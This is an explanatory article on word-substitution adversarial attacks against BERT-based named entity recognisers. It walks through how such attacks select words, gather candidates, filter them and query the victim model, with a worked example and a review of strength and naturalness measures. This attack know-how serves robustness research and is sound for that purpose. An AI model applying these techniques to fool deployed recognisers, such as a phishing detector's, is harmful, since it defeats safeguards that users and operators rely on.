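# Naturalness and attack strength in word-substitution attacks on named entity recognition

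## How word-substitution attacks on entity recognition work

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and labelling each with a type, such as person, place or organisation. It is a basic step in information extraction, and search and translation systems often include it. Recent recognisers are mostly neural networks built on pretrained language models and, like other neural networks, they can make errors when an input they handle well is changed slightly. A word-substitution attack searches for such errors by replacing a few words of a sentence until the recogniser mislabels a name it had labelled correctly. Researchers use these attacks to learn which clues a model depends on, and they often add the resulting sentences to its training data to make it more robust.

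The program takes replacement words, called candidates, from a candidate source. This source may be a dictionary of synonyms, a vector space in which words of similar meaning lie close together, a language model that proposes words for a gap, or a list of names. Sources differ in how natural the altered sentence reads and in how often the recogniser fails on it. It is not obvious whether sources that produce more natural text also cause fewer recogniser errors, and the evidence needs careful reading.

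### Labels, names and F1

A recogniser assigns a label to every word of a sentence, ordinary words included, which makes NER a case of sequence labelling. The running example is an invented sentence:

> Wilson offered free rackets before the tournament in New York.

It builds on a case from Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, where the word "rackets" tells the model that "Wilson" is a company, while "tournament" tells it much less. The correct labels are these:

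| Wilson | offered | free | rackets | before | the | tournament | in | New | York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | O | O | O | O | O | O | O | B-LOC | I-LOC |

B marks the first word of a name, I marks any further word of the same name, and O marks a word outside all names. A suffix on B and I gives the type of name, so "New York" is labelled B-LOC, I-LOC. Tjong Kim Sang explains the scheme in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* with the example "Del Bosque", labelled B-PER, I-PER. The B label separates neighbouring names of the same type. Four types give nine possible labels, a B and an I for each type plus O. The model scores all nine labels for every word and assigns the one with the highest score.

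Evaluation counts whole names. A name is correct only if the model finds exactly the right words and the right type. Precision is the share of the names found by the model that are correct, recall is the share of the names in the text that the model found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the model mislabels "Wilson" as a person but labels "New York" correctly. It has found two names, one of them correct, in a text that contains two, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, even though nine of the ten words have the right label. A wrong type lowers F1 more than a missed name does. If the model had missed "Wilson", precision would be 1, recall 0.5 and F1 about 0.67.

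Studies of these attacks often use the same three datasets. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder) describes the English part of CoNLL-2003, which consists of Reuters news stories with four types of entity: persons, locations, organisations and a miscellaneous class. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, 2013), from the Linguistic Data Consortium, holds 2.9 million words of news, conversation and web text in English, Chinese and Arabic. Its manual lists eleven types of name and seven of value, such as dates and sums of money. W-NUT 2017 contains six types of rare and newly emerging names from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and StackExchange, and is by far the hardest of the three. The best system evaluated in *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues) reached an F1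 of 41.86 out of 100, while the best English system in the CoNLL-2003 competition had reached 88.76 fourteen years earlier.

### Adversarial examples and access to the model

The model under attack is the victim model. In most of the NER studies it is BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, with an added layer that turns BERT's output for each word into label scores. An adversarial example is an altered input on which the victim errs, although the correct answer is known and the victim handled the original correctly. The second condition keeps the count honest. As TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains, the software skips every input that the model already gets wrong, since there is nothing left to attack. (TextAttack is an open-source Python library that many of these studies build on.)

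An attack on NER can change either the names in a sentence or the words around them. A context attack changes only the surrounding words. *SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) gives an example from CoNLL-2003 in which replacing "standings" with "ranking" stops BERT from recognising "Super G" as a name. An entity attack keeps the context and replaces the name with another of the same type, such as one country with another.

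Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim model. With white-box access, they know the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each input word affects the output. With black-box access, they can only submit texts and read the output, which usually includes more than the final labels. Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, call their attack black-box because it uses no knowledge of the training data, parameters or architecture, but it does read the victim's raw score for each label. The attack would not work in this form against a service that returned only labels.

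Researchers first built substitution attacks for text classification, where a model gives one label to a whole text. TextAttack's catalogue includes two from 2018, by Alzantot and colleagues and by Kuleshov and colleagues, which swap words for their neighbours in a vector space. In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) attacked medical entity recognisers with typing errors and synonyms of medical terms. In 2021, Dirkson and colleagues described this as the only earlier attack on NER models, while Simoncini and Spanakis counted one more, which altered the word vectors inside the model rather than the words themselves. Both 2021 papers adapted classification methods to NER. More recently, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares three attacks on classifiers, finds that all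 of them tend to replace proper nouns, and proposes NER as a possible remedy.

### Why text is harder to alter than an image

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. In a well-known case, a classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a pig, but labels it an airliner with very high confidence after faint noise is added. The two pictures look identical to a human viewer, so the correct label is clearly still "pig".

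A pixel can become one per cent brighter without a viewer noticing, but a reader can see when one word replaces another. Edits to text can be invisible only below the level of the word. TextAttack, for example, includes a method that inserts characters with no visible form or swaps letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. An attacker who replaces whole words needs another standard of sameness, and usually requires the new sentence to paraphrase the old one. *BBAEG* (2021), an attack on classifiers of biomedical text, identifies the same two difficulties, that the input is discrete and that the new text must stay coherent with the original. Substituting a word doesn't guarantee a paraphrase, or even a grammatical sentence, so the designer has to add rules that reject implausible candidates.

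### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide every attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Roth, Gao and colleagues, in a later survey, treat the many attacks that modify single tokens as different choices of the same four parts. The division is useful because published attacks often share most of their parts. TextFooler, a widely used attack on classifiers, takes its candidate substitutes from the same kind of word vectors as the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and differs mainly in its search method.

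The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded and measures how close it has come. For a classifier, a simple score is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the victim gives to the correct class. In NER one sentence may contain several names, so Simoncini and Spanakis average a score over the words that belong to names. A name word that still has its correct label contributes 1 − p, a mislabelled one contributes 1, and words outside names are not counted. If the victim gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 at "Wilson" and 0.98 at both "New" and "York", the score is (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02) / 3, or about 0.05. If "Wilson" is then mislabelled as a person, the score rises to about 0.35. The score does not increase when the victim mistakes an ordinary word for a name, so it does not guide the attack towards producing false names.

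Dirkson and colleagues target one named entity at a time and count some attacks as partial successes. In one of their examples, replacing "bought" with "purchased" makes BERT miss the first two words of "Republic of China" while still labeling "China" as a location.

The transformation proposes candidate replacements for a word, and attacks differ in where they get them. BAE, an attack on text classifiers, hides the word and uses BERT to predict replacements. BERT-Attack also uses BERT but leaves the original word in the sentence. Other attacks look the word up in the dictionary WordNet.

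Constraints reject unsuitable candidates. Common ones forbid changes to stop words (such as "the" and "in"), require the replacement to have the same part of speech, limit the share of words changed, or require a minimum sentence similarity, which is the cosine between numerical encodings of the old and new sentences. Attacks on NER need a few more. When Simoncini and Spanakis adapted BERT-Attack, they barred it from changing names or introducing new ones, so "Amsterdam" could not replace an ordinary word. Such rules can still miss substitutions that change an entity's correct label. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing "rackets" with "guidance" makes "Wilson" a person in "Wilson offered free guidance before the tournament in New York". A model that then labels "Wilson" as a person has arguably made no error.

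The search method determines which words to replace, in what order, and which candidates to keep. Trying every combination is rarely feasible because four words with 50 candidates each already give more than six million possible sentences. Most attacks therefore use a greedy search, which ranks the words by importance and works down the list, though some use genetic algorithms. Chen and colleagues instead select words by a fixed rule and replace each with a random WordNet synonym or a language model's suggestion, without testing alternatives on the victim model.

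### A context attack, step by step

Dirkson and colleagues' method, which adapts TextFooler, illustrates the four parts. In the example below, the target is "Wilson", and all scores and candidates are invented.

The attack first ranks the context words by how much each affects the victim model's prediction. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened sentence to the model, and records how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion makes the model choose a wrong label, the attack adds the rise in that label's score to the drop. The ranking excludes stop words and other names, which leaves four words.

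| Word deleted | Score for organisation | Score for person | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.0 | 1.0 | – |
| rackets | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 + 2.5 = 6.4 |
| tournament | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| offered | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| free | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Without "rackets", the victim model labels "Wilson" as a person, so the attack starts with "rackets". For a name of several words, the attack would sum the importance over all the words in the name.

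Next, the attack gathers up to 50 neighbours of "rackets" as candidates from a vector space adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each candidate must have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. Dirkson and colleagues chose this threshold because earlier work had used 0, which allows pairs such as "cat" and "dustpan". A threshold of 0.5 still allows "bought" to become "obtained". Suppose the search returns "racquets", "paddles", "scams" and "noisy".

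The first of two filters then removes "noisy" because it is an adjective rather than a noun. The second removes "scams", which is a noun, because the sentence containing it falls below the required sentence similarity of 0.8.

The attack then submits the two remaining sentences to the victim. "Racquets" changes little, and "Wilson" stays an organisation. With "paddles", the score for organisation drops to 2.6 and the score for person rises to 3.0, so the label flips and the attack stops with "Wilson offered free paddles before the tournament in New York." It has changed one word in ten and queried the victim seven times: once for the original, four times for the deletions and twice for the candidates. If both candidates had flipped the label, the attack would have kept the one with the higher sentence similarity. If neither had, it would have kept the one that lowered the organisation score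 more and moved on to "tournament".

### Constraints and the comparison of sources

The filters in this procedure can weaken the attack by removing substitutions that would have worked. "Scams" might have fooled the victim as well, but it was never tested. For a single candidate source, the direction of the effect follows almost entirely from logic. A stricter constraint removes candidates and adds none, so a search that tried every remaining combination could succeed no more often than before.

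A synonym dictionary offers words that resemble the original word, whatever the rest of the sentence says, while a language model that fills a gap offers words that fit the rest of the sentence, whatever word stood there before. The language model's words could easily read better and also mislead the victim model more often, because nothing ties them to the original meaning. Testing this requires keeping the other parts of the attack the same. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing published attacks as they stand, because a higher success rate may come from a better source of words, a better search, or merely looser constraints. Constraints differed widely in the 2021 NER papers. Dirkson and colleagues required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 for their synonyms, while Simoncini and Spanakis, whose substitutes came from BERT, set the threshold at 0.4.

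## How attack strength and naturalness are measured

### Measures of strength

The simplest measure of strength is the loss of F1, the victim's F1 on the original sentences minus its F1 on the altered ones. Chen and colleagues measure it after changing a fixed number of words in every sentence, five in their comparison of synonyms with language-model substitutes. The attack does not stop when the victim makes an error, so the loss is an average over sentences that were easy and hard to attack. The loss also covers every kind of error. For example, if a new word in the context makes the victim find a name where there is none, precision falls and so does F1.

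Other studies report an attack rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Simoncini and Spanakis count by sentence, and an attack succeeds if the victim mislabels at least one name. Dirkson and colleagues count by name. They take only names that the victim labelled correctly at first, build a separate altered sentence for each, and report the percentage that the victim then mislabels completely. They also report a partial success rate for names in which the victim mislabels at least half the words but not all, which excludes one-word names such as "Wilson". In the earlier example, "Republic of China" is a partial success because the victim mislabels two of its three words.

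Simoncini and Spanakis also report the L-Score, which is the percentage of names in a sentence that the victim model gets wrong, averaged over the sentences where the attack succeeded.

These measures can differ widely for the same attack. Suppose an attack alters two sentences, one with a single name and one with four. The victim model labelled all five names correctly before the attack, but afterwards it gives the wrong type to one name in each sentence.

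| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate per sentence | 2 of 2 sentences | 100% |
| Share of all names mislabelled | 2 of 5 names | 40% |
| L-Score | mean of 100% and 25% | 62.5% |
| Loss of F1 | 100 − 60 | 40 points |

If the victim model had missed the two names instead of giving them the wrong type, F1 would fall by only 25 points and the other figures would not change. The attack rate per name could be higher than 40%, because Dirkson and colleagues would attack the longer sentence four times, targeting a different name each time.

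Counting by sentence also raises the attack's measured success rate when sentences contain many names. If each name had an independent 20% chance of being mislabelled, the attack would succeed on 20% of sentences with one name and 59% of sentences with four.

### SeqAttack's goal function

SeqAttack, the software that Simoncini and Spanakis released, guides its search with the average score described earlier. In symbols, it is

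G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where n is the number of name words in the sentence, and g is 1 − p for a name word that keeps its correct label and 1 for a mislabelled one. Suppose "New" still has its correct label at a probability of 0.8 and the victim has mislabelled "York". Then "New" scores 0.2, "York" scores 1, and G = (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6.

G is not an attack rate, and a failed attack can score higher than a successful one. If two name words are both still labelled correctly, each with probability 0.45, the attack has failed but G is 0.55. If one of ten name words is mislabelled and the other nine are labelled correctly, each with probability 0.99, the attack has succeeded but G is only 0.109.

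SeqAttack also has a strict version of the function, which gives no score when an attack only changes a B label to the I label of the same entity type, or the reverse. In a sentence from CoNLL-2003, changing two numbers turned the label of "Caen" from B-ORG into I-ORG, which the ordinary function counts as an error but the strict one does not. Simoncini and Spanakis used the strict version for their main comparison of attacks. Dirkson and colleagues exempt only changes from I to B, so "Caen" would count as a success under their definition.

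### Fluency and sameness of meaning

An altered sentence can go wrong in two independent ways. Compare these versions of the running example:

> A. Wilson offered expensive rackets before the tournament in New York.
>
> B. Wilson offer free rackets before the tournament in New York.

Sentence A is fluent but makes a different claim from the original, while Sentence B is ungrammatical but a reader still takes it to mean the same thing. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, draw the same distinction with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", where replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar. Neither fault necessarily changes the labels in NER. For example, "Wilson" is a company in both A and B.

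A and B have the same modification rate, because each changes one word in ten. The rate is calculated in several ways. Dirkson and colleagues divide by the number of words outside names, which gives one in seven (14%) for the same edit. Simoncini and Spanakis divide by all words and count an inserted word as one change. Dirkson and colleagues also treat the rate as a measure of strength, since a model that makes errors after fewer changes is easier to fool.

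### Sentence similarity and the Universal Sentence Encoder

Most of these studies measure similarity of meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe two versions in *Universal Sentence Encoder*. The more accurate one is a transformer, the type of network that BERT also uses. It computes a vector for each word that takes the other words into account, then adds these vectors, correcting for sentence length. The faster one averages vectors for single words and word pairs and passes the average through another network. They trained both versions on Wikipedia, news, discussion forums and question-and-answer pages, and on sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other.

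If u and v are the vectors of the original and the altered sentence, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Cer and colleagues preferred a score based on the angle, 1 − arccos(sim) / π, which worked better on average. A cosine of 0.878 is about 0.84 on the angular scale, so a threshold is hard to interpret unless the study states which scale it used.

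On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, the angular score correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.78 for the transformer and 0.72 for the faster version. Attacks are harder for the encoder to judge because the two sentences share nearly all their words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this case on news texts from a classification dataset. They took the words that TextFooler had changed and replaced between one and ten of them with words of a single kind, such as synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in the wrong sense, antonyms or random words. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left it at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower. The scores for the different kinds of word overlapped so much that no threshold could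 separate good substitutions from bad ones, and the other encoders they tried behaved similarly.

Sentence A would therefore probably pass the filter, although its meaning has changed. Sentence B would rightly pass too, since changes of word form gave the highest similarities in the experiment. So a high similarity is weak evidence that the meaning is unchanged, though a very low one is still a good reason to reject a candidate.

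A stricter threshold helps to some extent. Morris and colleagues generated altered film and restaurant reviews at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, using an encoder based on BERT, and asked ten people about each of 100 examples per threshold. On average, the raters agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. Morris and colleagues also used the raters' judgments of word pairs to set a minimum similarity of 0.9 between a word and its substitute. The NER studies used much lower thresholds: 0.4 and 0.8 for sentences, and 0.5 for words where there was a word threshold. The sentence thresholds are not exactly comparable, however, because they come from different encoders.

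Older measures compare the original and altered sentences by the words or characters they share. For machine translation, *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) compares three of these measures with human judgements of meaning on attacked sentences. The best, chrF, which counts shared character sequences, correlated with the human judgements at 0.61 when the substitutes were neighbours of the original words in a vector space.

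### Perplexity and grammar errors

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n words it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)] )

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a word after the words before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. Lower values suggest more fluent text.

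A four-word sentence whose words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 4.5. If an attack replaces the last word with one that is a hundred times less likely, perplexity rises to about 14. In a forty-word sentence, the same substitution at the end would raise it by only 12%. Average perplexity therefore depends heavily on the length and style of the texts. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexities from about 60 to 360 for the BAE attack on five classification datasets.

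The same paper shows that perplexity does not measure whether a change preserves meaning. Under GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The typo keeps the meaning but gets by far the worst score. Perplexity would likewise tend to flag sentence B but not sentence A. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* warns against using perplexity to judge whether an alteration is imperceptible, though it is still informative about fluency, which is a narrower property.

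Perplexity also favors candidates that come from a language model. It is lower for words that are likely in their context, and a language model chooses its candidates in much the same way. Part of any advantage these candidates have in perplexity therefore comes from how it is measured, especially if the model that supplies the words resembles the one that scores them. *R&R* (2021), an attack on classifiers, uses perplexity to guide how it generates sentences, and computes it with a fine-tuned BERT rather than GPT-2. BERT predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, so its figures are on a different scale.

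The other automatic measure of fluency is the number of grammar errors. LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, finds them with thousands of handwritten rules, supplemented by statistics on unusual word sequences. Simoncini and Spanakis subtract the number of errors in the original sentence from the number in the altered one. Morris and colleagues report the share of altered texts that have more errors than the originals, and *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) reports the rate of increase in errors.

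LanguageTool should flag sentence B and not sentence A, but it is unreliable at detecting the kind of error in B. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form. The program then reported 0.97 errors per text, so it missed more than three-quarters of them. A low error count can therefore mean that an attack produces good grammar or that it makes mistakes that LanguageTool has no rule for. The second is a particular risk when the attack itself uses LanguageTool as a filter, because the search then keeps only the errors that the program misses, and the count of detected errors is guaranteed to be zero.

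### Human ratings

People can judge both fluency and meaning if the questions separate the two. Dirkson and colleagues asked four doctoral students with a background in linguistics to rate grammaticality on a five-point scale. Each student rated altered sentences without having seen their originals. This prevents bias, but it also means the ratings don't measure whether the meaning was preserved.

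A fuller set of measures comes from a study of attacks on sentiment classifiers by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. It has five:

- Validity is the share of altered texts to which raters give the original label.
- Suspiciousness is the share that raters believe a computer has altered.
- Detectability is the share of changed words that raters can point out.
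- Grammaticality is the share of texts in which raters see errors, or see new errors when shown the original.
- Meaning has two scores from 1 to 4, one for how clear the text is by itself and one for how well it preserves the original.

Suspiciousness comes closest to naturalness because it measures whether readers believe a person wrote the text. Its scores should be compared with a baseline, since raters also suspected 21% of the unaltered texts.

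The wording of a question also affects how people rate altered sentences. Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They recommend asking whether an alteration preserves the meaning, and accepting it only if the average answer is at least "agree".

Recent attack papers keep the older measures and add new judges. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports encoder similarity and perplexity, and has four people judge label, meaning and naturalness separately. *LBA* (2026) uses the Universal Sentence Encoder and GPT-2, but adds GPT-4o as a judge and reports how often GPT-4o gives the altered text the original label. In *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on document retrieval, a language model is told to ignore meaning and rate fluency from 1 to 5, so sentence A should score well. Language-model judges may give high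 ratings to phrasing that a similar model would produce, so their ratings need to be compared with human judgement, as an encoder's do.

### The trade-off stated formally

The conflict between strength and plausibility can be written as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original sentence, y its correct labels and f the victim. Let C(x) be the set of all sentences that the attack can build from x with candidates from one source. The attacker wants to

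maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in C(x)

subject to sim(x, x′) ≥ ε and mod(x, x′) ≤ ρ

Here L is the victim's loss, which is high when the victim gives the correct labels a low probability. The minimum similarity is ε, and the maximum share of changed words is ρ. The formula applies the original labels to the new sentence, so a high loss indicates an error only if those labels are still correct after the substitution.

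Loosening a constraint (here, lowering ε or raising ρ) cannot reduce the highest attainable loss for a single source, but the steepness of the trade-off has to be measured. On short film reviews, Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement, and its success rate against a BERT classifier fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. When they removed the new constraints one at a time, the rate was 11.6% without the grammar check, 28.7% without the sentence threshold, and 52.9% without the word threshold. Requiring close synonyms therefore lowered the success rate much more than requiring correct grammar, at least as far as LanguageTool can detect grammatical errors.

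A practical search may not reach the maximum. Morris and colleagues ran two search methods under identical constraints on the same reviews. TextFooler's greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts under loose constraints and 10.6% under strict ones, while a genetic algorithm reached 95.0% and 12.0%. The greedy search missed some adversarial examples, but it needed far fewer queries (77 per text under the loose constraints, against more than 3,200 for the genetic algorithm). Loosening a constraint can even make a greedy search fail where it had succeeded before. The search may choose a newly allowed substitute for the first word because it looks best at that step, then find no successful attack from there and never try the sentence that would have worked.

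The same reasoning cannot rank two different sources, because the sentences that WordNet can produce and those that BERT can produce overlap, but neither set contains the other. One source dominates another if it is at least as strong at every setting of ε and ρ and stronger at some. To find out whether that ever happens, a study has to run both sources at several settings with the same victim, word selection and search. A single result for each source is rarely enough. If one has an attack rate of 30% at a mean similarity of 0.92 and the other has 40% at 0.88, the first might or might not match the second once its threshold is relaxed.

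Dominance becomes rarer with more than two measures. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that six of their nine attacks were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other attack was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This result has limited value because the comparison covered only the raters' judgements, not attack strength, and because an attack needs to do well on just one of many measures to avoid being dominated.

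### Why published figures are hard to compare

The NER studies count in different units and also start from different texts. Simoncini and Spanakis selected 256 test sentences in which the victim mislabelled at most a tenth of the names. Dirkson and colleagues drew 500 sentences from each dataset, each with at least one name and one verb, and attacked only the names that the victim had labelled correctly. Loss of F1 also includes names that the victim had already mislabelled, which an attack cannot make worse.

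Thresholds vary at least as much. Chiang and Lee list the similarity settings of several attacks on classifiers, among them CLARE, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model:

| Attack | Minimum cosine | Text compared | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.7 or less, depending on the dataset | whole sentence | original |
| CLARE | 0.7 | 7 words on either side of the change | original |
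| TextFooler | 0.878 | 7 words on either side of the change | original |
| BAE | 0.936 | 7 words on either side of the change | previous version |

The last two columns can matter as much as the threshold. One changed word is a larger part of a short extract than of a whole sentence, so the same threshold is stricter for an extract. BAE applies its threshold, which looks the most demanding, to each step separately, so small shifts can add up. If every comparison covered the same words, two steps that each just met the threshold could lower the cosine similarity with the original to about 0.75.

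Chen and colleagues name the Universal Sentence Encoder but cite the paper on DeCLUTR, a different model, so it is unclear which encoder they used and whether their similarity scores are on the same scale as those in the other NER studies.

The attack rate depends on how many queries and how much time an attack is allowed. Simoncini and Spanakis allowed 512 queries and 120 seconds per sentence in their main comparison, but only 45 or 60 seconds when they tested retrained models. Dirkson and colleagues' attack continues until it succeeds or runs out of words to change. A time limit also makes the result depend on the computer, and it puts a slow candidate source, such as a large language model, at a disadvantage against a dictionary. *LBA* instead compares attacks at fixed numbers of queries, which removes the influence of hardware.

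The most misleading practice in measuring naturalness is averaging over successful attacks only, as Simoncini and Spanakis do for modification rate, similarity and grammar errors. Suppose source P succeeds on 20 easy sentences with a mean similarity of 0.95. Source Q matches P on those sentences and also succeeds on 20 harder ones, which need more changes and have a mean similarity of 0.85. Q's average is then 0.90, so its higher attack rate appears to come at the expense of faithfulness, although P did not do better on any sentence. Averaging over only the sentences where both sources succeed would remove this effect.

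## When a substitution changes the correct label

The measures of attack strength described so far all rely on the original labels still being correct after the substitution. Let g(x) be the correct labels of a sentence x. A substitution that turns x into x′ preserves the labels if g(x′) = g(x). Otherwise, researchers have to work out g(x′) and score the victim against that. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a study of worked examples in language model prompts, uses both approaches. For logic problems it makes only changes that keep the answer, but in sentiment analysis it lets the answer change and updates it, so "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" becomes a negative example.

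In NER, a substitution must leave the correct label of every word unchanged, and a single nearby word may decide one of those labels. Text classification has only one label to preserve, and several words usually support it. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on text classifiers, includes a news item about a cycling medal in which the attack changed "of the Netherlands" to "of the Dutch". The item is still about sport, so its topic label is still correct. But CoNLL-2003 labels countries as locations and nationalities as miscellaneous, so the correct entity label would have changed.

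### The "guidance" case

When "guidance" replaces "rackets" in the running example, Chen and colleagues take the correct label of "Wilson" to change from B-ORG to B-PER. (A company can offer guidance too, and some annotators might disagree.) Scoring against the original labels then reverses the result:

| Victim's label for "Wilson" | Scored against the original label | Scored against the new label |
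|---|---|---|
| person | error, attack succeeds | correct, attack fails |
| organisation | correct, attack fails | error, attack succeeds |

If the victim model predicts "person", it is right, but its F1 still falls from 1 to 0.5 and SeqAttack's goal function rises as it would after a real error. If it predicts "organisation", it may be relying on the familiar brand name and ignoring the context. Researchers want to find this kind of weakness, but the study records the attack as failed.

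These mistakes are systematic, because a search that tests candidates on the victim model tends to select those that lower the score of the original label. With a good recogniser, that score should fall furthest when the correct label has changed. A perfect recogniser would change its prediction only when the correct label had changed, so every recorded success against it would be false.

Chen and colleagues' own attack does not search in this way, so it picks label-changing words only as often as the source supplies them. They expect both of their sources to keep the labels valid, but do not report checking this. A list of synonyms for "rackets" should not contain "guidance", but a masked model could well suggest it, because the model is given only "Wilson offered free … before the tournament in New York", and "guidance" fits the gap.

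### Safeguards and what they miss

The most basic safeguard in a context attack is to leave the names unchanged. This prevents trivial successes, such as replacing a place name with a person's name and counting the victim model's new answer as an error. It does not rule out the "guidance" substitution, which replaces an ordinary noun.

Simoncini and Spanakis reject candidates that are names, but this rule can also fail because some words are names only in certain contexts. "Prince" is an ordinary noun but also a make of racket, so changing "Wilson offered free rackets" to "Wilson offered Prince rackets" creates a new name. A victim model that labels "Prince" as a name is correct, but its F1 falls because the original label at that position is O. SeqAttack's goal function is unaffected.

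Matching the part of speech is mainly a check on grammar. "Rackets" and "guidance" are both nouns, so it would allow one to replace the other. A stricter filter that separates singular from plural would reject "guidance" but accept "lessons", which suggests a person just as strongly. Part-of-speech matching also misses some grammatical errors. Dirkson and colleagues found that their filter had let "open" become "openness", probably because "open" can be more than one part of speech, and had allowed phrases such as "one dossiers".

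In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) rely on a similar standard. They replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words that BERT ranks between 100th and 200th for the gap, hoping to make the sentence unusual but still grammatical. They generate several versions of each sentence and choose one that lowers the performance of a weaker recogniser. This choice could favour versions in which the correct label has changed, and they report no check for that.

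Attacks that insert words also need a rule for labelling them. CLARE can insert words as well as replace them. When Simoncini and Spanakis adapted it to NER, they labelled every inserted word O and, if the word split a name, adjusted the B and I labels of the two parts. Inserting "historic" into "New York" would then give B-LOC, O, B-LOC, which follows the labelling scheme but is wrong because "New" by itself is not a place. The O label can also be wrong, because an inserted word may become part of a name. If an attack adds "City" after "New York", a victim model that correctly finds the three-word name will not match the labels, which still mark only "New York". The risk of wrong labels is highest when the inserted word is next to a name. *PiMRef* (2025), which presents a phishing detector that includes an entity recogniser, tests the recogniser by inserting words from BERT directly before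 the target.

SeqAttack's strict goal function ignores changes between B and I labels. These changes can be trivial, as in the "Caen" example, but they are sometimes real errors. If a table lists "France Italy" side by side and the victim model changes the label of "Italy" from B-LOC to I-LOC, it has merged two countries into one name. F1 counts this error but the strict function ignores it, which can make an attack look weaker than it is. Ignoring B/I changes also has no effect on changes of entity type, such as the one in the "guidance" case.

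Someone therefore has to check the altered sentences. Dirkson and colleagues' raters judged only grammaticality. Outside NER, *S1-Evo* (2026) attacks decision models by adding misleading text. It takes 100 successful attacks from each of four benchmarks and uses language models to check whether the original answer is still right under the rules of the task. The models classified it as still right in about 97% of cases. Sampling successful attacks makes sense because any false successes are among them. For NER, annotators could label a sample of the altered sentences from scratch, without seeing the victim model's output.

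### When meaning changes but labels do not

A context attack that preserves a sentence's meaning also preserves its labels, because each unchanged name still refers to the same thing and has the same type. The labels can also stay correct when the meaning changes, as in the version with "expensive" rackets. In sentiment classification, by contrast, changing "wonderful" to "terrible" in a review would usually invalidate the example by changing its correct label.

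An entity's type depends on what kind of thing the name refers to. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, give the example "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". Only a person can abdicate, so the verb reveals the type of the name. Replacing "abdicated" with "ascended" would make the sentence false, but the name would still refer to a person, because only a person can ascend a throne. Many other antonyms also apply to the same type of entity, such as "win" and "lose" for teams or "hire" and "fire" for companies.

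Changing a name to another of the same type can also make a sentence false while leaving its labels correct. Dirkson and colleagues mention replacing "Japan" with "China" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan"; "China" is still a location. One attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday", which alters a fact, but both words are dates under the OntoNotes scheme.

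Context also decides the label less often than the "guidance" case might suggest. Agarwal and colleagues chose 200 words that a recogniser using only context had failed to label correctly, hid each one in its sentence, and asked annotators for its label. The annotators' majority answer was right for only 47 words. When they saw the same words without their sentences, it was right for 132. For many of these words, the word itself is better evidence of the label than its context, so changing the context is less likely to change the label. These were hard cases, however. On 20 words that the recogniser had labelled correctly from context, the annotators were right 85% of the time from context alone.

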